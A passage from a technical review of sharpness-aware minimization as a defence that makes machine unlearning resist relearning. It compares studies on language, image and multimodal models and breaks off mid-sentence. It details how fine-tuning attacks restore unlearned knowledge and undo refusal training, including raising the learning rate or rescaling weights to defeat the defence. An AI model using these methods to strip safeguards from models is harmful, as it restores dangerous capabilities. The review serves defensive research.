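A ceiling may hide part of SAM's effect for the weaker methods. After 100 passes, plain NPO is back at the original level on Cyber, and a model that got there more slowly would have the same score. Models unlearned with CIR are still well below the ceiling after the attack, so any protection from SAM is easier to see.

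### Three epochs of harmful fine-tuning

Zloczower and colleagues instead studied how to stop an attacker from training a chat model to comply with harmful requests. They applied six defences, including NPO+SAM, to each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr. They then fine-tuned every defended model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers at each of three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each run made three passes over the data, or 27,000 examples.

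At 21 points during each run, an automated judge rated, from 0 to 1, how useful the model's answers to 1,000 other harmful requests would be to the person asking. Zloczower and colleagues also tracked the model's average accuracy on four standard capability tests.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. This count includes rises as small as 0.022, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is more useful. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the undefended model ended at 0.528 and the six defended ones between 0.515 and 0.527, so NPO+SAM made almost no difference to the final result. The defences usually did not delay the rise much either. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

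Twelve of the 72 runs used NPO+SAM, but Zloczower and colleagues show those results only as curves in charts. On Zephyr, the NPO+SAM model and the undefended model were both already more harmful at release than the other defended models. The defence had apparently not worked well on Zephyr from the start, so the Zephyr runs provide little evidence about how long its protection lasts. Fan and colleagues got their main results on Zephyr.

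The poor start may be due to how Zloczower and colleagues adapted the method. They used harmful answers instead of biology papers as the forget set, and safe answers and ordinary instructions as the retain set, which turns the method into a kind of refusal training. A model that refuses to write a harmful answer usually still contains the knowledge needed to write it, so the attacker only has to undo the refusal.

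Zloczower and colleagues also trained the defence through low-rank adapters, small added matrices that can change the original weights in only a few directions. They attached these to the query and value matrices, two parts of the attention layers. The attacker's adapters had twice the rank and also covered the attention output and the feed-forward blocks. SAM probably shifted only the defence's adapter weights, in which case the training did not prepare the model for changes elsewhere.

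These runs are therefore better evidence about SAM as safety training than about SAM as protection for unlearned knowledge. Zloczower and colleagues used a single random seed per run and chose the NPO+SAM settings partly using results on the same capability questions they report.

VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) was the only defence that held on Zephyr. Like SAM, it trains against worst-case weight changes, which it adds to safety training, and it emphasises the examples that a model forgets most easily. The defended Zephyr's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate, but its capability at release was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model. On Qwen3 with VAA, the highest learning rate raised harmfulness to 0.363 and reduced capability from 0.455 to 0.255, which would leave the attacker with a much less useful model.

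### A temporary collapse on the Harry Potter books

In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) attacked NPO+SAM on the MUSE books as a baseline for their own method, PRISM. Their most striking result is also a loss of usefulness during the attack. The table compares NPO+SAM with their version of NPO that includes a retain loss. "Retained" is the score on questions the model should still be able to answer, and "forgotten" is the score on questions about the unlearned books.

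| Attack steps | NPO, retained | NPO, forgotten | NPO, verbatim | NPO+SAM, retained | NPO+SAM, forgotten | NPO+SAM, verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| 75 | 49.3 | 14.3 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 13.3 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 57.4 | 33.8 | 17.6 | 60.7 | 35.4 | 15.6 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 69.4 on retained knowledge, 45.9 on questions about the books and 99.7 on verbatim memorisation. Unlearning with NPO+SAM cut the retained-knowledge score to 32.8. The score then fell to 8.7 after 50 steps of relearning and rose to 60.7 after 100.

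Yan and colleagues count the drop as a failure and call it catastrophic collapse. It could also be a small setback for the attacker, whose model at step 50 is worse than the one they downloaded. None of the knowledge about the books has returned by then, so the attacker has no reason to stop. By step 100, the attacker has recovered much of the forgotten knowledge, and the model answers the retained questions almost twice as well as it did at release.

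A collapse would protect the model only if it lasted. The early version of TAR also disrupted only the start of an attack. In the test on books, SAM doesn't even delay the attacker much. After 75 steps, the score on forgotten knowledge is 13.3 with SAM and 14.3 without it.

It is also doubtful that SAM causes the collapse. In a second attack, which used only 100 forget texts, the retained score after 50 steps fell to 18.4 for NPO+SAM but to 6.0 for NPO without SAM. PRISM, which includes a SAM step, dropped only from 49.6 to 46.6 in the main attack. When Yan and colleagues removed the SAM step, PRISM's score dropped from 45.6 to 13.5.

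A difference in settings may explain why NPO+SAM did so badly in the main attack. On the book data, Yan and colleagues gave NPO+SAM a coefficient of 1.0, apparently the weight on the retain loss, and gave NPO and PRISM 2.5. NPO+SAM started with a slightly higher retained score than NPO, so the lower weight had done no visible harm before the attack, but it could still have left the model less stable.

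The PRISM tests provide some independent support for SAM. After 100 attack steps, PRISM's verbatim memorisation was 6.8 with the SAM step and 16.7 without it. Increasing the radius $\rho$ from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered verbatim memorisation after the attack from 21.4 to 5.1, and lowered the retained score by about 3 points both before and after the attack. The SAM step didn't give the same protection against relearning the plot, since the score on forgotten questions was 33.0 with it and 32.3 without.

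Some of the apparent recovery on the forgotten books may not be restored memory, because an attack that repairs a damaged model will raise its scores on them anyway. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) reports that a model retrained without the books scores 14.3 on verbatim memorisation and 28.9 on questions about them. After 100 attack steps, NPO+SAM scores close to the first figure and not far above the second. The comparison is rough, because the original models in the two studies scored differently on the same questions.

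On the MUSE news articles, 100 steps of relearning raised verbatim memorisation to 53.3 for NPO+SAM and 57.8 for NPO with a retain loss, close to the 58.3 measured before unlearning. NPO without a retain loss stayed at 12.3, but its score on retained data had fallen to zero before the attack.

### The cost at equal forgetting

Choi and colleagues tuned several unlearning methods to a similar level of forgetting and then compared how well the models kept their other abilities. They did not run a relearning attack. On Zephyr, every method brought accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions close to 25%. MMLU accuracy was 41.4% for NPO+SAM and between 53.5% and 54.2% for the other three methods, compared with 58.1% for the original model.

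The 41.4% score is close to the 42% that Fan and colleagues reported for NPO+SAM, but it may not be a separate confirmation. Unlike the other methods' scores, it did not vary at all across repeats, so Choi and colleagues may have tested one fixed model several times.

They suggest that pushing hard for robustness on the forget side causes the loss of ability. But their WMDP comparison leaves out plain NPO, which caused most of the damage in Fan and colleagues' tests.

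The damage can be much worse on other models. When Yan and colleagues applied NPO+SAM to Ministral-8B, biology accuracy fell from 55.2% to 25.4%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 64.0% to 23.8%. The model was then no better than guessing on either test, so resistance to relearning would be of little use.

An ablation by Choi and colleagues suggests what causes some of the drop in accuracy on knowledge the model should keep. Their method, SAUL, applies SAM to both the forget and retain losses, and its controller can switch off the forget updates once the prediction loss on the forget set reaches a chosen level. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, using a Llama model with about 1 billion weights. The original model scored 81.9 on a combined measure of accuracy on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts.

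| | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 61.2 | 57.3 |
| With controller | 66.0 | 72.8 |

SAM lowered the score when nothing limited the forgetting, but raised it when the controller stopped the forgetting. This fits SAM's tendency to enlarge the forget gradient, which can make a run without a stopping point forget more than necessary. Stopping at a set level might therefore avoid much of the damage from SAM. It might also reduce resistance to relearning if that resistance comes partly from forgetting each text more thoroughly, which Choi and colleagues did not test.

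### Why the results differ

The three groups that attacked NPO+SAM changed several things at once, so no single difference explains their results.

| | Fan and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Zloczower and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Four chat models | ICLM-7B |
| Material removed | Biology papers | Short factual statements | Harmful answers | Harry Potter books |
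| Main attack | 20 to 60 texts, up to three passes | Up to 100 passes over 80% of the facts | Three passes over 9,000 examples | 50 to 100 steps on forget texts |
| Scored on | Biology exam questions | The other 20% of the facts | Other harmful requests | The same books |
| End of unlearning | After 125 steps | At a limit on Wikipedia loss | At the best validation score | At the best epoch |

Attack length probably matters most. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy early in the attack, while the model was still relearning, whereas Xiao and colleagues measured the highest accuracy reached during a very long attack. A defence that makes the attacker train three times as long would do well in the first test but make no difference in the second. Fan and colleagues' scores also suggest that length matters, because SAM's advantage over plain NPO shrank when the attacker used more texts.

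The choice of test data can't explain the gap between those two groups. The attacker is much less likely to train on the answers to a held-out test, so that test should have favoured the defender, yet NPO+SAM lost all its protection on Cyber.

Attack length doesn't explain the results on the Harry Potter books either. In models unlearned with NPO, verbatim memorisation rose to 17.6 under Yan and colleagues' attack and to 67.52 under Fan and colleagues', so by this measure Yan and colleagues' attack was milder. A mild attack should favour SAM, but the forgotten knowledge came back at almost the same rate with and without it. The different retain weights are one possible reason, and the dip in general performance makes the early scores hard to interpret.

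The stopping rule may have helped SAM in the original tests. Fan and colleagues' NPO+SAM model had lost about half of its MMLU margin over guessing, compared with only about an eighth for Xiao and colleagues' Cyber version. General damage can slow relearning. But plain NPO was almost as damaged in Fan and colleagues' tests and recovered much faster, so damage can explain only part of SAM's advantage there.

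The effect of the model is harder to isolate, because none of these groups ran both a short attack and a long held-out attack on the same NPO+SAM model. Xiao and colleagues have already used the necessary method to test minor-component unlearning. They saved a checkpoint after every epoch of unlearning, attacked each one separately, and compared pairs that started at nearly the same accuracy. Doing this for NPO with and without SAM, and recording accuracy after every pass of the attack, would show how long SAM delays relearning.

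## Sharpness-aware unlearning in image classifiers and multimodal models

Small image classifiers take less compute to test than language models, so researchers can retrain one from scratch without the forget set to see how a model that never saw those images would behave. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) also chose the optimiser separately for the original training and for the unlearning, so they could compare the effects of flatness at each stage.

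### How SAM treats retained and forgotten images

Their main unlearning method is GradDiff, which image researchers call negative gradient or NegGrad. They write it with a single weight $\alpha$:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\ell_r(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_f(\theta)$$

Tang and Khanna apply SAM to this whole sum, whereas Fan and colleagues apply it only to the forget loss $\ell_f$.

Their theory covers a toy network with two layers. Each image has $P$ patches. One patch holds the signal $\varphi$, a pattern that identifies the class (with its sign reversed for the other class). The rest hold random noise $\xi_i$ that is peculiar to image $i$. The weights of a filter, a unit that detects patterns, are then

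$$w = w_0 + j\,\kappa\,\frac{\varphi}{\|\varphi\|^2} + \frac{1}{P-1}\sum_i \zeta_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}$$

where $w_0$ is the starting value and $j$ is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on which class the filter supports. The number $\kappa$ measures how well the filter has learned the real pattern, and $\zeta_i$ measures how much it has memorised the noise in image $i$.

Chen and colleagues had proved in 2023 that SAM limits this memorisation in ordinary training. A filter with a ReLU unit learns from a patch only while its response to the patch is positive. For a training image, SAM's uphill shift lowers the correct class's response. If the shift lowers a filter's response to a noise patch from 0.2 to −0.1, the unit switches off and the filter learns nothing from the noise.

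The loss for a forget image has the opposite sign, so SAM's uphill step raises the unit's response, say from 0.2 to 0.5. The unit therefore stays on, and its filter keeps fitting the noise. Tang and Khanna prove that, under SAM, the noise memorised from retained images stays below a constant, while the noise memorised from forget images can grow with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, as it does without SAM.

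When a network fits the noise in a forget image, it learns to misclassify that image based on its peculiar details. Tang and Khanna see this as an advantage when a law requires the removal of specific records. But this forgetting may be fragile, since the network can learn a new response to an image without losing what it had already learned about it.

In this theory, SAM's benefit comes entirely from the retained images, so the version Fan and colleagues used would not provide it. The theory therefore doesn't explain their results, and it makes no prediction about relearning.

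Tang and Khanna also derive a minimum for the retain weight, $\alpha \ge |R|/(|F|+|R|)$, where $|R|$ and $|F|$ are the numbers of retained and forget images. This minimum is about 0.93 in their main experiments. The proof has a gap, because it sets the total gradient over all the retain batches equal to the total over the much fewer forget batches. Tang and Khanna draw the same number of images from each set at every step and assume equal gradients per image, so the retain and forget gradients should balance at $\alpha = 0.5$.

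In practice, performance began to fall while $\alpha$ was still above 0.93. One likely reason is that a misclassified image produces a much larger gradient than a correctly classified one, so the forget images have more influence on the updates as unlearning succeeds. However, as the theory predicts, models trained and unlearned with SAM tolerated a lower $\alpha$ than models that never used it.

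### What SAM improves before any attack

The main experiments use ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. Tang and Khanna built three forget sets of 3,000 images each: the images with the highest memorisation scores, those with scores closest to 0.5 and those with the lowest scores. An image's memorisation score is the chance that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the chance that a model does so without training on it.

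They rate each unlearned model by a "tug of war" score:

$$\big(1-(A_r^{*}-A_r)\big)\,\big(1-(A_f-A_f^{*})\big)\,\big(1-(A_t^{*}-A_t)\big)$$

The $A$ terms are accuracies on retained, forget and test images, and the starred terms are those of a model retrained without the forget set. A model that matches the retrained one scores 1, or 100%.

SAM raised GradDiff's average score from 81.8% to 83.5% by protecting accuracy on retained images, but it weakened the forgetting. On the middle set, accuracy rose from 93.2% to 98.9% on retained images and from 60.3% to 80.1% on forget images. Tang and Khanna found the same pattern when they compared the models' full output distributions with those of retrained models. On that set, SAM brought the outputs closer to the retrained models' outputs on retained and test images but moved them further away on forget images.

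### Sharp MinMax

The weaker forgetting led Tang and Khanna to propose Sharp MinMax, which divides the weights into two groups. On CIFAR-100, 30% of the weights do the forgetting and the rest look after the retained images. The retain weights train with SAM. The forget weights train towards a deliberately sharp solution, in the hope that the model will overfit to the forget images and get them wrong without disturbing anything else. For these weights the objective is

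$$\min_{\theta_F}\; \ell(\theta_F) - \Big[\max_{\epsilon}\, \ell(\theta_F+\epsilon) - \ell(\theta_F)\Big]$$

The bracket is the sharpness from the first section, and the minus sign in front rewards the model for increasing it.

Sharp MinMax gave the best tug-of-war scores on CIFAR-100. With ordinary pretraining and SAM during unlearning, it averaged 91.3%, compared with 83.5% for GradDiff with SAM.

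It is less certain that the forget weights end up in a sharp region. The published pseudocode negates the prediction loss on forget images, then takes a step that a comment labels as SAM. With a standard SAM optimiser, this is the same calculation that Fan and colleagues use for GradDiff, and it would make the forget loss flatter. Sharp MinMax matches its description only if the forget optimiser handles the second half of that step differently. The descriptions are also inconsistent about whether the forget weights are those with the largest or the smallest gradients on forget images.

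### Relearning on CIFAR-100

To test relearning, Tang and Khanna fine-tuned each unlearned model for one pass over its forget set and measured how much accuracy on those images rose. They used three small learning rates. The table gives the rise in percentage points at the lowest and highest of these, averaged over the three forget sets.

ASAM is a version of SAM that scales the shift in each weight to that weight's size. The "random labels" method trains the model on forget images with random labels that change on every pass.

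| Unlearning method | Ordinary pretraining, rate 0.002 | ASAM pretraining, rate 0.002 | Ordinary pretraining, rate 0.004 | ASAM pretraining, rate 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 8.6 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| GradDiff + ASAM | 8.5 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Sharp MinMax | 13.1 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 18.5 |
| Sharp MinMax + ASAM | 8.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Random labels | 7.1 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
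| Random labels + ASAM | 6.2 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.5 |

Tang and Khanna conclude that SAM consistently makes unlearning more resilient. But for GradDiff with ordinary pretraining, ASAM makes almost no difference. It lowers the rise by 0.1 points at the lowest rate and increases it by 0.2 points at the highest. Tang and Khanna give no error bars for this test, so differences of that size mean little. The effect is much weaker than the one Fan and colleagues found for GradDiff on hazardous biology.

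ASAM reduces the rise most for Sharp MinMax, from 13.1 points to 8.3. The plain "Sharp MinMax" row appears to be the divided model trained by ordinary gradient descent, because its tug-of-war scores elsewhere match that model exactly. If so, dividing the weights made the forgetting easier to undo, and ASAM only brought the rise back to about the level of GradDiff. Flatness on forget images also can't explain the improvement, since the method is supposed to make that part of the model sharp.

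A rise in accuracy is hard to interpret without the starting point. If the relearning test used the same models as the main results, with an ASAM radius of 1, average forget accuracy for the divided model rose from about 61% to 75% without ASAM and from 50% to 58% with it. The model with ASAM had forgotten more and also recovered less. But ASAM gave no such advantage for random labels, where both models ended at nearly the same accuracy, rising from 45.2% to 52.3% without ASAM and from 46.3% to 52.5% with it.

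The averages also hide large differences between the forget sets. A model can classify the least memorised images correctly without ever having seen them. The model unlearned with GradDiff still got 97.8% of them right, so accuracy on that set could rise by only 2.2 points.

Reteaching is the problem with the most memorised images, because the attacker trains on the correct labels of the same images used in the test. Tang and Khanna already had retrained models, so they could have attacked those as a control to provide the baseline that is missing for language models.

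The attack is also mild. Unlearning took ten passes at a learning rate of 0.02, while the attacker made one pass at no more than a fifth of that rate.

### Flat before unlearning or flat during it

Pretraining has a more consistent effect. In 17 of the 18 comparisons across the three learning rates, the model pretrained with ASAM relearned more than the one with ordinary pretraining. The differences are usually between 0.5 and 2.5 points, and the one exception is a difference of 0.04 in the other direction.

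This makes sense if flatness preserves whatever the model can do when training ends. After the original training, the model still fits the forget images, and a flat solution keeps that fit when the weights change. Unlearning then has to move the weights out of a wide region where the model fits these images, and an attacker may not have to move them far to get back in. Tang and Khanna did not test this explanation. Models pretrained with ASAM might instead learn faster during any fine-tuning, including on new images.

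The difference suggests using SAM during unlearning and not expecting a flatter original model to help. When the model had also been pretrained with ASAM, using ASAM during unlearning reduced relearning in every comparison, so it may partly correct a problem that flat pretraining creates.

Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, found a benefit from the training before unlearning, but they measured something else. In grokking, a network fits its training data, makes little progress on new data for a long time, and then suddenly improves. They applied the same unlearning methods to checkpoints from before and after this jump, which took about 500,000 training steps on CIFAR-10.

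Unlearning usually did less damage to the grokked models. Liang and Li unlearned 15% of the images from two classes using SCRUB, a method that trains the model to match its old outputs on retained data and diverge from them on forget data. Afterwards, the grokked network had 81.9% accuracy on the test set and 79.5% on the forget images, while the earlier checkpoint had 73.1% and 85.4%, respectively.

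Liang and Li attribute this to better separation between the forget and retained images. Before grokking, the gradients for the two sets pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.999 in one network. Afterwards the cosine was 0.426, so a step that removes the forget images should disturb the retained ones less. However, the grokked network classifies all its training images correctly, so its gradients are probably small and may depend on a few difficult images, which could account for some of the fall in the cosine.

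They ran a similar comparison on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using gradient ascent to remove 15% of the chosen images:

| Model | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Forget accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before grokking | 89.6% | 24.8% | 11.8% |
| Spline-based comparison model | 92.7% | 14.5% | 15.9% |
| Grokked | 92.8% | 48.3% | 6.4% |

Liang and Li included the spline-based model to separate the effects of structure and accuracy. It started with almost the same accuracy as the grokked model but ended with the worst test accuracy of the three, so starting accuracy alone doesn't explain the grokked model's advantage. But none of the three unlearned well. A model retrained without the forget images still classified 84.0% of them correctly, because it could recognise them from similar examples, and had a test accuracy of 84.6%. Liang and Li count lower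 forget accuracy as better, but 6.4% is far below what removing the data should produce.

Liang and Li report that training with SAM brings some of grokking's benefits without the five or six times longer training that grokking requires. These benefits concern how cleanly a model forgets, and the tests did not include a relearning attack. Clean forgetting may even conflict with resistance to relearning. In one test at the 15% forget rate, a grokked network needed 5 to 8 unlearning steps, compared with 15 to 20 for an ordinary network. If fewer steps also mean a smaller change to the weights, an attacker may have less to reverse.

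### Erasing object hallucinations

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, often describe objects that are not in the picture. Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, use SAM to remove this tendency. The target of unlearning here is a type of error rather than a private or dangerous fact.

The training data is collected automatically, following an earlier method called EFUF. A model writes captions for photographs, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image, rates each phrase that names an object. Low-scoring phrases become the forget set. High-scoring phrases and reliable whole captions make up two retain sets. The three sets contain about 30,000 training examples in total.

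The new method, SARE (sharpness-aware robust erasure), minimises

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}(\theta+\epsilon) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}(\theta) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}}(\theta)$$

The first loss is the negative of the prediction loss on hallucinated phrases. The other two are ordinary prediction losses on the correct phrases and the whole captions. The method is Fan and colleagues' GradDiff+SAM with two retain terms and a radius of 0.05.

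Fang and colleagues attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning them on 60, 100 or 140 of the original hallucinated examples. In a separate test of accidental relearning, they fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 samples from the original training data, using low-rank adapters. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image. Before unlearning, this figure was 49.4% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl-7B.

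| | LLaVA, EFUF | LLaVA, SARE | mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | mPLUG-Owl, SARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 41.8 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| Relearning, 60 examples | 45.8 | 34.6 | 50.5 | 42.3 |
| Relearning, 100 examples | 46.5 | 35.4 | 55.2 | 44.9 |
| Relearning, 140 examples | 48.9 | 34.6 | 59.1 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.2 | 37.9 | 58.6 | 47.2 |

On LLaVA, 140 examples undid 93% of EFUF's improvement and about 1% of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, the figures were 60% and 26%. With 1,600 test images, the standard error of each score is a little over one percentage point, so the difference between the methods is too large to be explained by which images were chosen.

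The ordinary fine-tuning test matters more in practice, since few people would deliberately teach a model to hallucinate. It undid 23% of SARE's improvement on LLaVA and 31% on mPLUG-Owl, compared with 84% and 58% of EFUF's. This supports the idea that SAM helps against accidental relearning.

These results may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. A model that has stopped hallucinating has learned to rely more on the image, which gives it a correct answer to produce instead, whereas a model that has unlearned virology has no such replacement. Fang and colleagues also train only the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model. If the relearning attack changed the same layers, it changed exactly the weights that had been trained with SAM.

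SARE was also very sensitive to its settings. In separate results on LLaVA, the chosen settings gave a hallucination rate of 29.1%. Reducing the radius to 0.01 raised the rate to 44.0%, and increasing it to 0.15 raised the rate to 50.2%, about the level of the original model. A radius of 0.10 kept the rate low, at 29.5%, but reduced the score on yes-or-no questions about which objects are present from 85.9 to 70.6.

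Raising $\lambda_1$ from 0.3 to 0.4 gives the forget loss more weight, yet it also brought hallucinations back to 50.4%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too strong a penalty disrupts the model's language. That is hard to reconcile with a model that hallucinates about as much, and writes about as well, as it did before unlearning. With only one score for each setting, it is impossible to tell whether the method works only in such a narrow range or whether some runs failed to unlearn.

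## Is flatness what gives the resistance?

Fan and colleagues claim that SAM slows relearning by making the forget loss flatter. Their experiments show that SAM-trained models relearn more slowly in short attacks. The experiments would give the same result if SAM slowed relearning in some other way, so separate evidence is needed to show that flatness is the cause.

Their best evidence is that more smoothing seems to bring more resistance. With RMU, they shifted the weights either in layers 5 to 7 or in layers 1 to 7 during SAM training. The wider shift gave a smoother-looking loss and a model that better resisted three passes over 20 forget texts. They also varied SAM's radius on the MUSE books, where lower scores after the attack are better for the defender:

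| Radius $\rho$ | Retained knowledge | Verbatim memorisation after attack | Knowledge of the books after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAM | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| 0.001 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.01 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| 0.1 | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

Verbatim memorisation falls as the radius grows from 0.001 to 0.1, but knowledge of the books rises again at the largest radius. A larger radius can also make training suppress the forget texts more strongly, so the sweep can't separate the effect of flatness from that of stronger forgetting.

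### A quadratic model of relearning

A simple model shows what flatness could do. Suppose the original weights sit at a minimum of the attacker's loss, and unlearning has moved the model a distance $e$ away along one direction. If the loss has curvature $\kappa$ in that direction, it has risen by $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa e^2$ and its slope is $\kappa e$. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then multiplies $e$ by $1-\eta\kappa$, so the share of the unlearning left after $T$ steps is

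$$(1-\eta\kappa)^T$$

With $\eta\kappa = 0.1$, about 12% of the distance remains after 20 steps. With $\eta\kappa = 0.001$, 98% remains after 20 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Low curvature delays the attack but does not prevent it. The loss recovers faster than the weights because it depends on the square of the distance, so when 37% of the distance remains, only 14% of the rise in the loss remains.

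This fits the test results reasonably well. After three passes over 20 biology texts, NPO+SAM kept about 60% of its protection and plain NPO about 6%. If each pass removes a constant share of the remaining protection, that share is about 16% for NPO+SAM and 61% for NPO. NPO+SAM would then keep 18% after ten passes, 3% after twenty and practically nothing after the 100 passes that Xiao and colleagues used. Accuracy is not the same as distance in weight space, and three points are few for fitting a curve. Still, a delay of this size would reconcile Fan and colleagues' gains with the later failures.

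The model also weakens the claim that flatness causes the resistance, because recovery speed depends only on $\eta\kappa$, the product of learning rate and curvature, and the attacker chooses $\eta$. If a defence made the attacker's loss 100 times flatter in every direction, the attacker could raise the learning rate 100-fold and recover the knowledge just as fast. The sharpest direction limits the learning rate, since gradient descent diverges once $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. To slow an attacker who tunes the learning rate, the weight changes that cause the forgetting have to lie in directions that are flat compared with the sharpest one.

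The curvature in this model is also that of the attacker's loss, along the direction in which unlearning moved the weights. SAM flattens the forget loss along its gradient at the weights where unlearning ends. For NPO and RMU, flattening the forget loss does not necessarily make the attacker's loss flat.

### The size of SAM's shift

By the earlier rough estimate, SAM's radius of 0.01 amounts to an average change of about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ per weight, and a single Adam step can move the model 85 times as far. Fan and colleagues don't report the learning rate of their relearning attack or the number format of their weights.

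A later test gives an idea of how far a typical attack moves the weights. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, also unlearned biology from Zephyr with NPO, then attacked the model with forget texts. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and updated the weights once every four texts, so one pass over 60 texts takes 15 updates. If the optimiser was Adam and every step pointed the same way, they would move the weights about 13 units, or nearly 1,300 times SAM's radius.

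SAM's shift may be too small to register in some number formats. Many developers train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values lie about 0.00012 apart, roughly a thousand times the average shift. Adding the shift and rounding would therefore leave most weights unchanged. Only very small weights and weights with unusually large gradients would move. In 32-bit numbers, the gap is about $2\times10^{-9}$, so the shift would not be lost to rounding.

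If Fan and colleagues stored the weights in bfloat16 throughout, the SAM they ran would differ greatly from the one in their equations, and its benefit would have to come from the few weights that moved. Their released code should show which format they used. A direct check would be to measure the distance between the weights before and after the shift.

### What the loss plots show

Fan and colleagues support the causal claim with plots of the loss around each model. They pick two random directions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, move the weights along both, and draw the height

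$$z = \ell(\theta + x\,r_1 + y\,r_2)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss on the forget set. Around the plain NPO model, the surface changes sharply. Around the models trained with SAM and the four other smoothing methods, it looks much flatter. The same plots for the retain set hardly differ between methods, which suggests that the smoothing is specific to the forgotten material.

Plotting the prediction loss is useful because an ordinary attacker minimises that loss. But the claim that flatness causes the resistance is about the forget loss, which the plots don't show.

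The random directions are a bigger problem because they are almost perpendicular to the attacker's path, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001. A slice along a random direction mostly reflects the average curvature. For example, if a loss has 1,000 directions, one with curvature 1,000 and the rest with none, a typical random slice has a curvature of around 1, but gradient descent would find the sharp direction at once.

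The plots can therefore show that a model tolerates random changes to its weights, which might matter for rounding errors or fine-tuning on unrelated data. But they are weak evidence about whether it resists deliberate relearning. Better evidence would come from running a relearning attack, saving the weights along the way and plotting the loss along that path.

### Rescaling the weights

A more basic objection to sharpness is that rescaling a network's layers can change its sharpness without changing its outputs. Dinh and colleagues raised this in 2017, during a debate about whether flat minima help networks generalise.

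A simple network multiplies its input by one weight, $a$, and then by another, $b$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. At $a = b = 1$, the largest curvature of the loss is 2. Rescaling the weights to $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$ leaves the output unchanged for every input but raises the largest curvature to about 100. The same kind of rescaling is possible in large language models, for example between two of the matrices in each of Zephyr's feed-forward blocks.

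Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its outputs, so sharpness alone can't determine accuracy. It could still affect relearning, because rescaling changes the path of gradient descent, and two models that answer identically may relearn at different speeds. But an attacker with the weights can rescale them before fine-tuning, with very little compute. Protection that comes only from the scale of the weights would therefore prevent accidental relearning at best.

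One reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure sharpness relative to the size of each weight, as ASAM does. This scale-free measurement would make it easier to test whether flatness causes the resistance, although training with ASAM hardly slowed relearning for GradDiff in Tang and Khanna's image tests.

### Deeper suppression

SAM might also slow relearning by making the model forget more thoroughly, independently of flatness. The usual scores would not reveal this, because NPO and NPO+SAM both score close to chance before the attack, and a model scores about the same there whether it has only just lost the answers or has suppressed them far more strongly.

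For example, suppose that knowledge becomes usable again once the forget texts are within a factor of $e^{10}$ of their original probability, and that each attack step makes them $e^{2}$ times more likely. If the texts start out $e^{50}$ times less likely than they were originally, the attack takes 20 steps. If they start out $e^{70}$ times less likely, it takes 30, although the slope is the same for both models and both score 0.75 before the attack.

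SAM could plausibly deepen suppression, since it makes NPO's weight fade more slowly and can enlarge the forget gradient. Fan and colleagues also found that smoothing moved the model's first few output tokens further from the original model's than plain NPO did, which is consistent with deeper suppression.

Some evidence counts against simple over-forgetting as the explanation for SAM's resistance to relearning. Stronger unlearning on the forget texts usually damages general ability, yet GradDiff+SAM resisted relearning much better than plain GradDiff and also scored higher on MMLU (46% against 43%).

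A matched comparison would test whether SAM's advantage comes from flatness or deeper suppression. Experimenters would train a model with plain NPO for longer and choose a checkpoint with the same prediction loss on unseen forget texts as the NPO+SAM model and a similar MMLU score. They would then attack both models at several learning rates and record accuracy after every update. If both relearn equally fast, deeper suppression accounts for SAM's advantage. If NPO+SAM is still slower, measuring curvature along the attack path could show whether flatness is responsible.

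### Which directions unlearning changes

Xiao and colleagues offer a different account, based on the hidden states. They recorded the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the forget set. Each output is a list of 4,096 numbers. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the outputs vary most from token to token. A few dominant components account for most of the variance, and thousands of minor components account for the rest.

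For each component $v_k$, they measured how much of the change made by unlearning the attack had reversed:

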